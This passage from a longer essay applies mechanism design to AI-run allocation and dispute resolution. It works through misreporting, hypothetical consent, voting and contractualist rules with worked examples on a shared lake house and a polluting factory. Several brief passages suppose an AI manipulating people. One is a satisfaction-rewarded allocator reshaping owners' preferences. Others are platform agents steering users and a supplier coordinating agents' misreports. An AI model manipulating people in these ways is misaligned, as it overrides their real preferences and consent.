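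## Honest reporting: what people gain by misleading the AI

The calculations so far have mostly used Ana's and Ben's real tastes. If the AI has to ask them, they may not tell it the truth. Ben has an obvious reason to understate how much he values clear water, since he would pay less for it. But he can also gain by misdescribing his taste in ordinary weeks, even when the owners have equal budgets.

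### A lie about summer

Ben wants to spend a quarter of his 12 tokens on summer, but suppose he tells the AI he wants to spend two-fifths. The AI then has him spend 4.8 tokens on summer and 7.2 on winter. Ana, who is honest, spends 9 on summer and 3 on winter. Together they spend 13.8 tokens on the 12 summer weeks and 10.2 on the 12 winter weeks, so a summer week costs 1.15 tokens and a winter week costs 0.85. Ben gets 4.8/1.15, or about 4.2 summer weeks, and 7.2/0.85, or about 8.5 winter weeks.

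This calendar gives him a utility of 4.17^(1/4) × 8.47^(3/4), or about 7.10, by his true tastes. He would have got 6.84 by reporting honestly, so he gains about 4%. Ana gets 7.8 summer weeks and 3.5 winter weeks, and her utility falls from 6.84 to 6.41, a loss of about 6%.

The lie works because Ben is the main buyer of winter weeks. When he claims to want fewer of them, their price falls by 15%. He gives up only half a winter week and gets 1.2 more summer weeks. The AI can make the simulated Ben ignore his effect on prices, but the real Ben knows about it when he describes his tastes.

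Ana can do the same. If each knows the other's tastes and exaggerates by the amount that benefits them most, Ben reports a summer share of about 0.37 and Ana reports 0.63. Ana then gets 7.6 summer weeks and 4.4 winter weeks, and Ben gets the reverse. Each has a utility of 6.63, about 3% less than if both had been honest, but neither can gain by being honest while the other exaggerates.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that this problem is not limited to markets. A rule for exchanging goods is truthful if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains, Hurwicz showed that in a standard exchange economy, no truthful rule can always produce an efficient result and also leave everyone at least as well off as with their starting shares.

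Suppose Ana and Ben each start with six weeks of each season. Leaving them with those weeks gives them no reason to lie, because the AI asks them nothing, but it is inefficient. Giving Ben the whole house also gives them no reason to lie, and it is efficient, but Ana loses all her weeks. The market calendar is efficient and makes both better off, but only if they report honestly. Hurwicz took up the subject because of the debate over socialist planning, according to *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018).

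### Why lying pays less in a large market

How much Ben gains by lying depends on how much his report moves prices. Suppose he is one of a thousand people, half with Ana's tastes and half with his, who share 500 identical houses through a single market. If he alone reports a share of 0.4, prices change by about 0.03%. He gets 4.8 summer weeks and 7.2 winter weeks, and his utility falls to 6.51, almost 5% less than if he had been honest. His best lie is now to report 0.2502, which raises his utility by about one part in ten million compared with honesty.

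Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish call a rule "strategy-proof in the large" if honesty becomes nearly the best policy as the number of participants grows, given reasonable uncertainty about what the others will report. Equal-budget markets like the one Wharton uses to assign courses meet this standard. Some other common rules fail it, including auctions in which winners pay what they bid. Bidders in those auctions gain by bidding less than the item is worth to them, however many rivals they have.

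Even if people gain little by lying, however, the result may not be good. Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out that in a large market where people report how much they would buy at each price, usually nobody gains much by misreporting, but the outcome can be far from the competitive one.

People can also misreport as a group. If all 500 people with Ben's tastes report 0.4, prices move to 1.15 and 0.85 and each person gains 4%, just as Ben did in the two-person case. Such a group would once have struggled to coordinate, but a company that supplied all their AI agents could coordinate them by changing one setting.

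### Paying people to tell the truth

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that grew out of Hurwicz's work, studies which results a designer can achieve when people keep information to themselves. One of its main tools is the revelation principle. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents bargain through some elaborate procedure, and Ana and Ben have each found the most profitable way to mislead the other. A new AI could ask both of them for their true tastes and then carry out the same deceptions for them. Neither would gain by lying to this AI, because it already uses the deception that benefits each of them most.

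The new procedure is truthful and leads to the same result as the old one. A truthful rule can therefore achieve anything that people can achieve with a complicated procedure in equilibrium. So if no truthful rule can do something, no other procedure can do it either, including an auction or a negotiation between AI agents, as long as people's tastes remain private.

When people can make payments, some truthful rules are efficient. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the best-known family of these rules between 1961 and 1973. Suppose a new dock costs $100 and is worth $80 to Ana and $60 to Ben. The AI asks each of them what the dock is worth to them and builds it if their answers total more than $100. Each then pays the cost minus the other's reported value, so Ana pays $100 − $60 = $40 and Ben pays $100 − $80 = $20.

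Ana's answer affects whether she gets the dock but not what she pays for it. Understating its value could only make her lose a dock she would gladly buy for $40. If Ben valued it at only $10, her price would be $90, and overstating could only get her a dock that costs more than it is worth to her.

But the two payments add up to $60 and the dock costs $100, so somebody else has to supply the other $40. Ana and Ben each come out $40 ahead, although their combined value for the dock exceeds its cost by only $40.

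Clarke's version avoids the shortfall but can collect too much. It splits the cost equally and adds a charge for anyone whose report changes the decision. Suppose the dock is worth only $30 to Ben, so he would rather not pay $50 for it. If Ana's report overrules him, she pays an extra $20, the amount he loses. The AI can't give this money to Ben, because he could then report a value of $21 and raise the payment to $29. It could give the money to a stranger, but then Ana and Ben together have $20 less.

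These rules need real money, since a charge in tokens that are worthless after the dispute would not discourage anyone with tokens to spare from lying. They also assume that what people would pay doesn't depend on their wealth. Honest reporting is harder to secure where these conditions don't hold. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if a rule chooses among three or more options and people may rank them in any order, someone can sometimes gain by lying unless the rule is a dictatorship.

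In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to balance the budget. Under their rule, reporting honestly is each person's best choice on average, given what they expect the others to report, but not in every case. The rule is fully efficient, but some people would do better by staying out, so it works only if participation is compulsory. An AI with the power to impose results could use it, but a delegate market could not rely on it because people can refuse a deal.

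### Two people and one week

Suppose Ana owns a week in August that Ben might buy. Each knows what the week is worth to them, but knows only that it is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the other. They each name a price in secret. If Ben's price is at least as high as Ana's, he buys the week at the price halfway between the two.

In the best equilibrium of this game, Ana asks for two thirds of her value plus $25, and Ben offers two thirds of his value plus $8.33, for all values at which they might trade. If the week is worth $40 to her and $60 to him, she asks for $51.67 and he offers $48.33. They don't trade, although any price between $40 and $60 would have helped both. They trade only if the week is worth at least $25 more to Ben than to Ana.

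The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) uses the sale of a piano to explain why sellers ask for too much. If Ana asks for slightly more than the piano is worth to her, she loses only sales on which she would have made almost nothing, and she gets a higher price on all the others. Ben has the same reason to offer too little.

Ana and Ben miss about 44% of the trades that would help them both, but lose only about 16% of the total gain, because the trades they miss are the least valuable. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other voluntary procedure can do better on average in this example unless an outsider subsidises it. More generally, they showed that if two people's private values are independent and either might value the good more, no such procedure can capture all the gains from trade. Better AI negotiators might help by finding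 the best equilibrium more reliably, since the same auction has other equilibria in which hardly anyone trades. But they could not exceed this limit while keeping their owners' values secret.

This weakens the Coase theorem, because clear rights and free bargaining are not enough to guarantee an efficient outcome when people have private information. It also gives designers another reason to care about who owns what at the start. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that if the government gives an asset to the wrong person, the right person may never manage to buy it.

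Joint ownership can help. If Ana and Ben each own half of the week, the higher bidder can buy out the other. Neither knows in advance who will buy, so each has reasons to bid high and reasons to bid low. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that equal co-owners in this position can always get the good to whoever values it most, without a subsidy and without making either worse off on average.

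### Krier's bargaining club

Krier's proposed remedy for homeowners who hold out for absurd sums is a bargaining club, which extends the problem of honest reporting to many people. Each member privately states the least they would accept for letting a developer build, and software turns the answers into a single offer. He says members do best by answering honestly, because overstating their minimum may prevent the deal and doesn't raise the common price everyone gets.

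What people gain by misleading the AI depends on how it sets the price. If everyone has to agree and everyone is paid the same amount, the price must be at least as high as the highest minimum anyone states. The person who states that minimum can raise their own payment by overstating it. Nobody knows in advance who that will be, so everyone has some reason to exaggerate.

Krier is right about honesty if the developer fixes the price before anyone answers. But a fixed price makes it hard to get everyone to agree. Suppose the developer offers $100,000 per home, the most it can pay, and each homeowner's true minimum is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $150,000. The average minimum is $75,000, so the building usually creates more value than it destroys.

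| Homeowners | Chance that the building is worth more than it costs them | Chance that all accept $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 44% |
| 10 | 97% | 1.7% |
| 50 | Over 99.99% | About 1 in 640 million |

Designing a better offer doesn't solve this. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement. They proved that if people's values are private and independent, then under very mild conditions the chance that the group reaches an efficient "yes" goes to zero as the group grows. This can happen even if everybody knows that "yes" is efficient.

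In a group of 50, one person's report is unlikely to decide the outcome, so a homeowner who would accept $20,000 risks little by claiming to need $150,000. To keep the homeowner honest, the club has to pay almost as much as the false claim would have brought, and the developer doesn't have enough money to do this for everyone. Faster agents don't help, because the theorem already assumes that negotiating is free.

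Homeowners may not want to join the club. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives examples involving shared facilities that can be closed to non-members. Even with clear rights and no transaction costs, the result can be inefficient, because some people do better by letting others pay for the facility and negotiating access once it exists.

Krier could reply that the theorem assumes people's losses are independent, while neighbours often suffer from the same noise and fumes. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, shows how a mediator can use this correlation when residents have to agree to a polluting plant. In the simplest version, each resident is either harmed or unharmed, and the mediator pays those who claim harm only if everyone claims it. An unharmed resident thinks it unlikely that all the others will claim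 harm, and so expects to gain little from a false claim. As the number of residents grows, the plant operates whenever it should, provided the mediator can borrow to cover rare but very large payments.

On average, the payments make up for the harm. But a resident who really is ill gets nothing unless all the neighbours report harm too, so people who dislike risk would have good reason to refuse this compensation.

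A group can also give up unanimity. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mentions research on villages that wanted to drain marshes or enclose open fields. French villages needed everyone's consent and English ones did not, which may partly explain why English farming became more productive between 1600 and 1800. Overruled villagers did not necessarily share in the benefits.

### Taxing what people claim

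Krier suggests that people who repeatedly name very high prices should lose voting weight or pay a regular tax on the value they claim. Someone who blocks a development by valuing their home at $10 million would then pay tax on $10 million. These penalties discourage absurd claims, but they don't generally make people honest.

Suppose the most a developer would pay for one resident's consent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $100,000. The resident names a price, pays a percentage of it as a fee, and has to sell if the developer is willing to pay that price. Without a fee, a resident whose true loss would be $40,000 does best by naming $70,000. A 40% fee lowers this to $50,000, and only a 60% fee lowers it to the true $40,000. But a resident who would lose $80,000 is honest only with a 20% fee. With a 40% fee, this resident names $70,000 to reduce the fee and may have to sell at a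 loss.

The right rate therefore depends on the loss that the AI is trying to discover. The fee also falls hardest on people with little money. In the speedboat dispute, Ben would not have sold his right to a quiet August for less than $1,000, but he could pay at most $200 for it. A 20% fee on his honest price of $1,000 would take the whole $200.

The tax can make unanimous deals easier because it drops Mailath and Postlewaite's assumption that nobody becomes worse off by taking part. Homeowners now have to pay for a right to refuse that they previously had for free. That may be reasonable in a neighbourhood that blocks every new building, but the resulting agreements are less voluntary than Krier's description of the club suggests.

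### An AI that does not need to ask

All these limits arise because people know things about themselves that the AI doesn't. If the AI knows that the August week is worth $40 to Ana and $60 to Ben, it can give Ben the week and have him pay Ana $50 without asking either of them. It can also compute the calendar from Ben's true summer share of 0.25, whatever he claims. This gives a simulated market an advantage over a delegate market, where each agent keeps its owner's information private and good trades fail as a result.

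Today's predictions of individual tastes are not accurate enough to simulate these markets, even when people are honest. The best predictions rely on interviews with people who had nothing to gain by lying. If his interview determined the calendar, Ben would have a reason to misstate his preferences.

He could also plant evidence. If the AI learns from his behaviour, he might spend a few summer weekends at the lake without enjoying them, and keep his winter trips off his phone. The lie about his summer share was worth about a quarter of a week in each season to him, so he would accept some inconvenience to make it believable. An AI with full information would detect this, because it would know about the hidden trips and his reasons for the visible ones. But honest people would lose their privacy too, and Postlewaite and Schmeidler observe that people may value privacy for its own sake.

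Even if the AI has full information, Ben can change what he really wants. He could join a summer sailing club in the hope of growing fond of it. If his true share reaches 0.4, his report is accurate and the AI gives him the same calendar as the lie would have. The AI may know that he joined to make winter weeks cheaper, but it still needs a rule about whether tastes acquired for that reason count. If it ignores them, it also has to decide how to treat people who take up a hobby partly for the hobby and partly for the calendar.

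Instead of changing his own tastes, Ben could train his AI agent to pursue a summer share of 0.4. The agent would not be lying when it reported this goal, so inspecting it for deception would reveal nothing. Full information about Ben would show that his preferences differ from the agent's, but the central AI could act on that only if it were allowed to disregard the agent and use Ben's own preferences, which it is not in a delegate market.

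Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold information to get better prices, and others to look for ways to exploit the agents' decision rules. They also warn that an agent supplied by a trading platform may steer its user towards what suits the platform. In that case, the false report might harm Ben himself.

Ben could gain even more by changing Ana's tastes. Suppose he sends her accurate articles about frozen pipes and thin ice until she wants to spend 95% of her tokens on summer. She mostly stops competing with him for winter weeks, and his utility rises about 13%, from 6.84 to 7.72. That is three times the gain he got by lying about himself. Full information wouldn't prevent this, since Ana's new preference is real and every article was true.

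Perrier calls this kind of influence a manipulation externality. A person's preferences depend on their history, including what they have learned and their past surroundings. A manipulation externality occurs when another party's action alters how that history shapes the person's preferences, and so changes which affordable bundles they prefer to their assigned one. The influence counts only if nobody has anticipated, priced, compensated or regulated it. Perrier exempts changes that come from a person's own legitimate learning or from public information. Ben's articles might qualify as public information, although he selected them to influence Ana.

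The AI that divides the weeks could do the same thing much more effectively. If its designers reward it for leaving people satisfied, it could persuade both owners to want six weeks of each season and then give them the even split. Perrier counts a change in preferences as benign for supporting an allocation with prices if it leaves people wanting nothing else they can afford. The even split would pass that test, since both owners would be content with it at one token a week. Passing shows only that the prices work, so the AI may still have had no right to change what Ana and Ben wanted.

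Full information makes this form of manipulation easier, because an AI that understands how Ana forms her preferences also knows which story about the ice would change her mind. Designers could limit the danger by making the AI use the preferences she had before it began talking to her. But if she has since taken up skating for her own reasons, an AI using her old preferences would give her too little winter.

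## From a computed result to a binding one: consent and rival rules

Suppose the AI knows Ana's and Ben's true tastes and has done nothing to change them. It gives Ana most of July, and Ben refuses to leave the house. He says he never sold her those weeks. The AI replies that he would have sold them, because he prefers 3 summer weeks and 9 winter weeks to an even split. Ben may agree and still ask why that obliges him to leave.

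### A contract that nobody made

John Rawls defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. In *The Original Position* (1973), Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", so it can't bind anyone by itself.

In Dworkin's example, two poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other is about to win and refuses. The first player points out that the second would have agreed before the game to a rule that hands dealt from a short deck are thrown in. Dworkin thinks this is only a way of saying that the rule is fair and sensible. If the second player could show that it wasn't, the hypothetical agreement would be no further reason to comply.

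The timing of hypothetical consent also matters. Suppose someone who doesn't know a painting's value would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court can't fairly make them sell it for $100 on Wednesday. The same objection applies to the two boats. Before the storm forecast, Ben would have agreed to pay Ana 30 if the storm hit her boat. If the AI takes the 30 from him after the forecast, it needs a better reason than that he would have agreed earlier.

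Dworkin's own later proposal for hypothetical insurance is consistent with this if the insurance is used only to measure how much a fair society would spend on compensating people for bad luck. Taxpayers then owe the premium because the scheme is fair, even though they never agreed to it.

Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent sometimes counts. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion if there is every reason to think he would agree. The man's will favours the treatment at that moment, so he loses nothing by not being consulted. This reasoning does not extend to Ben, who is conscious and refusing.

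*Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, a 2000 article in the Journal of Philosophy, defends contract theories that rely on hypothetical agreement. One line of defence is to stop claiming that such agreements bind people and use them only to find principles that can be justified to everybody. Rawls said that the conditions of his imagined choice matter because we already accept them, or could be persuaded to. Defending a simulated market in this way would mean justifying the starting shares and the information the AI gives the simulated parties.

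### Agreeing in advance to lose

In *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm in Common Law Adjudication*, Posner (1980) tried to base efficient rules on something closer to real consent. His model is a lottery, where someone who buys a ticket and loses can't complain because the chance of winning compensated them in advance.

Posner applied this to legal rules. Suppose drivers have to pay for the injuries they cause only if they were careless, and this makes insurance cheaper overall than if they always had to pay. Every driver then gains on average, including one whom a careful driver later injures. In Posner's view, the injured driver has in effect consented to go without damages.

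The legal philosopher Jules Coleman replied that this argument adds nothing to the case for efficiency. As Craswell (1992) explains, Posner had justified efficient rules on two grounds, that they are efficient and that rational people would consent to them. If the only reason to expect consent is that the rules are efficient, the second justification just repeats the first. The lottery player did consent, by buying a ticket, but Dworkin (1980) objected in *Why Efficiency?* that having an interest in a rule is not the same as consenting to it.

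The argument is weakest when people can tell in advance that they will lose. A pedestrian who never drives faces the risk of injury but saves nothing on car insurance. In the earlier example of a hundred small disputes between a richer Ana and a poorer Ben, the highest-bidder rule would give Ana about 481 points of satisfaction and Ben 111, while a coin toss would give each 250.

Someone with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben would get 296 points on average from the highest-bidder rule, so they might agree to it. But Ben knows that he is Ben, and agreeing would lose him more than half of what the coin would give him. Dworkin distinguishes what is in a person's interest before they know the outcome from what is in their interest afterwards. Posner's argument holds only if Ben doesn't know his own wealth.

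Glick and Lozada argue that the bias is general, because economists' definitions of efficiency favour people who already have assets, political influence or the money to go to court quickly. The book chapter *Consent* also finds that what Posner calls consent is a weakened form of it.

Posner's reasoning works better if Ana and Ben are equally rich, since each can then expect more from the highest-bidder rule than from the coin. But then both also have good reason to sign a real agreement, and the AI can ask them. This is harder with millions of drivers, who have to rely on legislatures to agree on their behalf.

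### Benefit, fairness and authority

A hypothetical trade might provide evidence that people benefit, a standard of fairness, or the authority to impose a result. These objections rule out the third role but not the first two, which both depend on how the AI sets up the simulation.

*Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency* assesses the gain from a contract by comparing each person's situation before and after signing. Nobody who signs is worse off than before, so there is no need to compare Ana's gain with Ben's. If Ben signs, he shows that he expects to benefit. An AI's prediction that he would sign is weaker evidence of this, and it is only as reliable as the AI's record of predicting people like him.

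A hypothetical trade is only as fair as the conditions in which it takes place. Ben gets 12 weeks from the market when budgets are equal, but 7.2 when Ana has 18 tokens and he has 6. If the first calendar is fair and the second isn't, the budgets must be the reason. The trade is still useful, because the principle that Ana and Ben have equal claims doesn't determine who gets which weeks, and the simulation turns it into a calendar.

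The authority to bind people has to come from something other than the simulation. Ana and Ben chose to hand their dispute to the AI, and Dworkin accepts that a real agreement about how to settle disputes is a strong reason to abide by the outcome, even for someone who misjudged their own interests. That agreement is why Ben should leave the house in July. If Ana had consulted the AI alone, the same calendar would only be advice. The neighbour across the lake never agreed to let the AI decide, so computing a price they would have accepted doesn't entitle it to make them put up with Ben's parties. For that, the AI would need a law that permits the parties.

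### Consent through an agent

A delegate market starts with real consent, since Ana appoints her agent and the agent can turn down offers. But suppose the agent makes 5,000 deals a day for her. If she spent all 16 of her waking hours reviewing them, she would have less than 12 seconds for each. If the agent misjudges her wishes in 1% of cases, it makes 50 bad deals a day, and if she checks 20 deals at random, she has only an 18% chance of seeing at least one of them.

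She is therefore consenting to a policy. This can be enough, as when an investor lets a fund manager choose shares. Her consent is more convincing if she understands the instructions, the agent asks her about large or unusual deals, and she can cancel those she regrets. The agent could also show her the 20 deals it is least sure about instead of a random sample, although this doesn't help when the agent is confidently wrong.

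Krier relies on competition to discipline the agents. He expects users to abandon those that serve them badly, especially once switching is very easy. That should work for failures people notice. But if each of the 50 bad deals a day costs Ana two cents, she loses $365 a year and may never find out.

Consent also requires an acceptable way to refuse. If people need an agent to use shops and streets, a person without one can hardly take part in ordinary life. Krier suggests that governments could fund basic agents for people on low incomes, much as they fund public defenders. This would give a poor farmer a competent negotiator, but the farmer might still have to sell pollution rights cheaply to get cash.

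Even so, a delegate market requires someone to ask the people affected. In another of Krier's examples, a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party has to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access. In a simulated market, the AI could close the beach after predicting what those people would have accepted.

### A factory beside a poor district

Adding numbers to Krier's example, in which 10,000 residents jointly name a price for a factory's emissions, shows how a market compares with other rules an AI could follow.

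Suppose the factory sells to 100,000 people elsewhere in the city and passes all its costs on to them. Of the residents, 9,800 would put up with the extra smoke for $200 a year each. The other 200 have severe asthma and would want $5,000. A cheap filter would halve everyone's loss, and a full filter would remove it.

| Option | Yearly cost to customers | Yearly loss to residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
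| No filter | $0 | $2.96 million | $2.96 million |
| Cheap filter | $2 million, or $20 each | $1.48 million | $3.48 million |
| Full filter | $4 million, or $40 each | $0 | $4 million |

A simulated market chooses no filter, because that option has the lowest total cost. The residents receive at least $2.96 million in compensation if they have a right to clean air, and nothing if the factory has a right to pollute. The choice of no filter also depends on the residents' poverty. If they were rich enough to demand three times as much for the same smoke, their loss would be $8.88 million and the AI would choose the full filter. Giving everyone equal budgets could have the same effect.

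In a delegate market, residents with a right to clean air could hold out for up to $4 million, since the factory would otherwise have to install the full filter. If they split this equally, each gets $400. That is enough for the 9,800, but it leaves each person with severe asthma $4,600 short of what they would accept. If the coalition decides by majority, the district would be agreeing to the smoke without the consent of the people it harms most.

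### Voting

Voting gives rich and poor residents an equal say. In 2024 Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that AI alignment should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Developers already combine preferences when they train a model on ratings from people who disagree. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that a standard training method implicitly applies a Borda count, which gives an option a point each time someone ranks it above another. Developers who want a different voting rule have to choose it deliberately.

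Every voting rule has problems. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish an AI that serves its operator from one that takes account of everyone it affects. They note that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that Kenneth Arrow proved no general method avoids such trouble unless one person dictates the result. They would have an AI follow only the rankings that nearly everybody agrees on. Most people in the city would agree that the factory must not release a gas that kills its neighbours, but they disagree about a filter that costs $40 each. On that question, the AI would have to wait for politics or the law to settle what the residents are entitled to.

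Suppose 70,000 customers want no filter, while 30,000 would rather pay than make their neighbours breathe the smoke. If the whole city votes, having no filter beats either alternative by 70,000 to 40,000, and the residents get no compensation. If only the district votes, the full filter wins. The result depends on who may vote, and somebody has to decide that.

Approval voting, in which people tick every option they find acceptable, leads to a compromise. Suppose the 30,000 sympathetic customers, the 9,800 residents without severe asthma and 50,000 of the customers who want no filter would also accept the cheap filter. The cheap filter then gets 89,800 votes, no filter gets 70,000 and the full filter gets 40,000. But a tick counts the same whether it comes from someone who would save $40 or someone who struggles to breathe.

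### Mediated agreement

An AI could also help people reach an agreement of their own. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2024 with a system called the Habermas Machine. People in small groups write down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafts possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and shows the group the winning statements. Members then criticise the draft they like best, and the system revises it.

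More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the study. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views often moved closer together. Like a simulated market, the system predicts what people will accept. But it then shows them the result and asks for their response, so they can correct it.

In the factory dispute, such a group might settle on the cheap filter, with extra help for people who have asthma. Or it might endorse a vague statement, such as that the factory should respect its neighbours, which would leave the filter decision open. The outcome depends heavily on who is in the group. If the organisers drew groups of five at random from the city's 110,000 people, 62% of the groups would include nobody from the district, and fewer than 1% would include anyone with severe asthma. The organisers could reserve places for the people most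 affected, but they would first have to decide who those people are.

### Contractualist reasoning

Contractualists hold that people should live by terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as an alignment target. Because working out such an agreement takes time and computing power, the paper recommends that an AI follow simple rules in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation when the stakes are high or the case is unusual.

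In one version of their proposal, the AI chooses the method *m* that maximises the expected value of

*∏ᵢ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)*.

Here *xₘ* is the arrangement the method leads to, *Δuᵢ* is person *i*'s gain compared with no agreement, and *C* is the cost of using the method. The first term is Nash's product. Multiplying Ben's utility numbers by ten makes this product ten times as large but leaves *C* unchanged. The AI may then choose a method with a higher *C* only because the scale changed, so the formula needs a common scale of welfare, which Nash's rule does not.

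Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with 120 easy cases and 120 hard ones. In the hard cases, breaking an ordinary rule would benefit everyone involved. In one type of case, an AI needs a protected file from a research collaborator whom it can't contact. Models told to follow rules did badly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a bargain were almost always right but produced the most text. Models told to choose between the two methods fell in between on both accuracy and the amount of text they produced.

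However, Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, using the ideal bargain as their standard. The experiment shows that models can reason about a bargain when asked to, but not that the file's owner would accept the result. The missing collaborator is at least a little like Dworkin's unconscious patient, but the factory's neighbours are easy to reach and could be asked.

In the factory case, the result of maximizing Nash's product depends on what happens without an agreement. Suppose the factory would then have to install the full filter, the parties can pay each other, and everyone values each dollar equally. Going without a filter saves $1.04 million more than it costs the residents, and the rule divides this equally among all 110,000 people, or about $9.45 each. The factory runs without a filter, most residents receive $209 a year, and those with severe asthma receive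 $5,009. If payments are impossible, the factory installs the full filter, because any weaker one would harm the residents. If the factory may pollute until the parties agree otherwise, the residents would have to pay for any filter, which would cost more than it is worth to them.

Levine and colleagues mention another standard, philosopher T. M. Scanlon's, which is to choose principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On a common reading, this means comparing individual complaints instead of adding them up. A person with severe asthma has a much stronger complaint about the smoke than any customer has about paying $40, so the standard favors the full filter. It would still do so if a billion customers had to pay $40 each, which many people would consider too much to spend on protecting 200 people.

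### Fair claims, and choosing between money and votes

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that an AI's designers owe a justification to everyone it affects, including people who don't share their values. They propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. The role-specific standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour would also be based on agreement.

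This approach doesn't produce a verdict until the process has happened. But if the process keeps the customers from exploiting the residents' poverty, people probably wouldn't accept a principle that lets some save $40 by making others seriously ill. The full filter seems the most likely result. Gabriel and Keeling's approach assumes that people who disagree about values can still agree on what makes a process fair, but the factory's owners might dispute that too.

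Krier's division between paying and voting doesn't settle the case, because the factory's emissions could be either a commercial matter or a matter for the community to vote on. If the AI treats them as commercial, the residents sell their clean air. If it treats them as a matter for a vote, the outcome depends on whether the whole city votes or only the district.

| Rule | What it assumes | Verdict |
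|---|---|---|
| Simulated market, residents own the clean air | A poor person's price measures their loss | No filter, with payment |
| Simulated market, factory owns the right to pollute | The factory is entitled to that right | No filter, no payment |
| Citywide majority | Everyone has a similar stake | No filter, no payment |
| Approval voting | "Acceptable" means much the same to everybody | Cheap filter |
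| AI mediation | The people in the room represent those outside | Probably the cheap filter and help for people with asthma |
| Nash's product, as used by Levine and colleagues | The outcome without an agreement is a fair baseline | No filter, with payment if the residents start with clean air |
| Strongest individual complaint | One can compare different people's losses | Full filter |
| Gabriel and Keeling's fair process | People with different values can agree on a process | Probably the full filter |
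| Krier's division | Someone can say which kind of issue it is | No filter with payment, or whatever the chosen electorate prefers |

An AI could quickly calculate several of these results, but it can't use the same rules to choose among them without favouring somebody. If the city voted on which rule to use, the 70,000 customers who want no filter could choose a citywide majority vote, which they would win. If the city auctioned the choice instead, the customers could outbid the district. The residents are protected only if they have some claim to clean air before any vote or auction.
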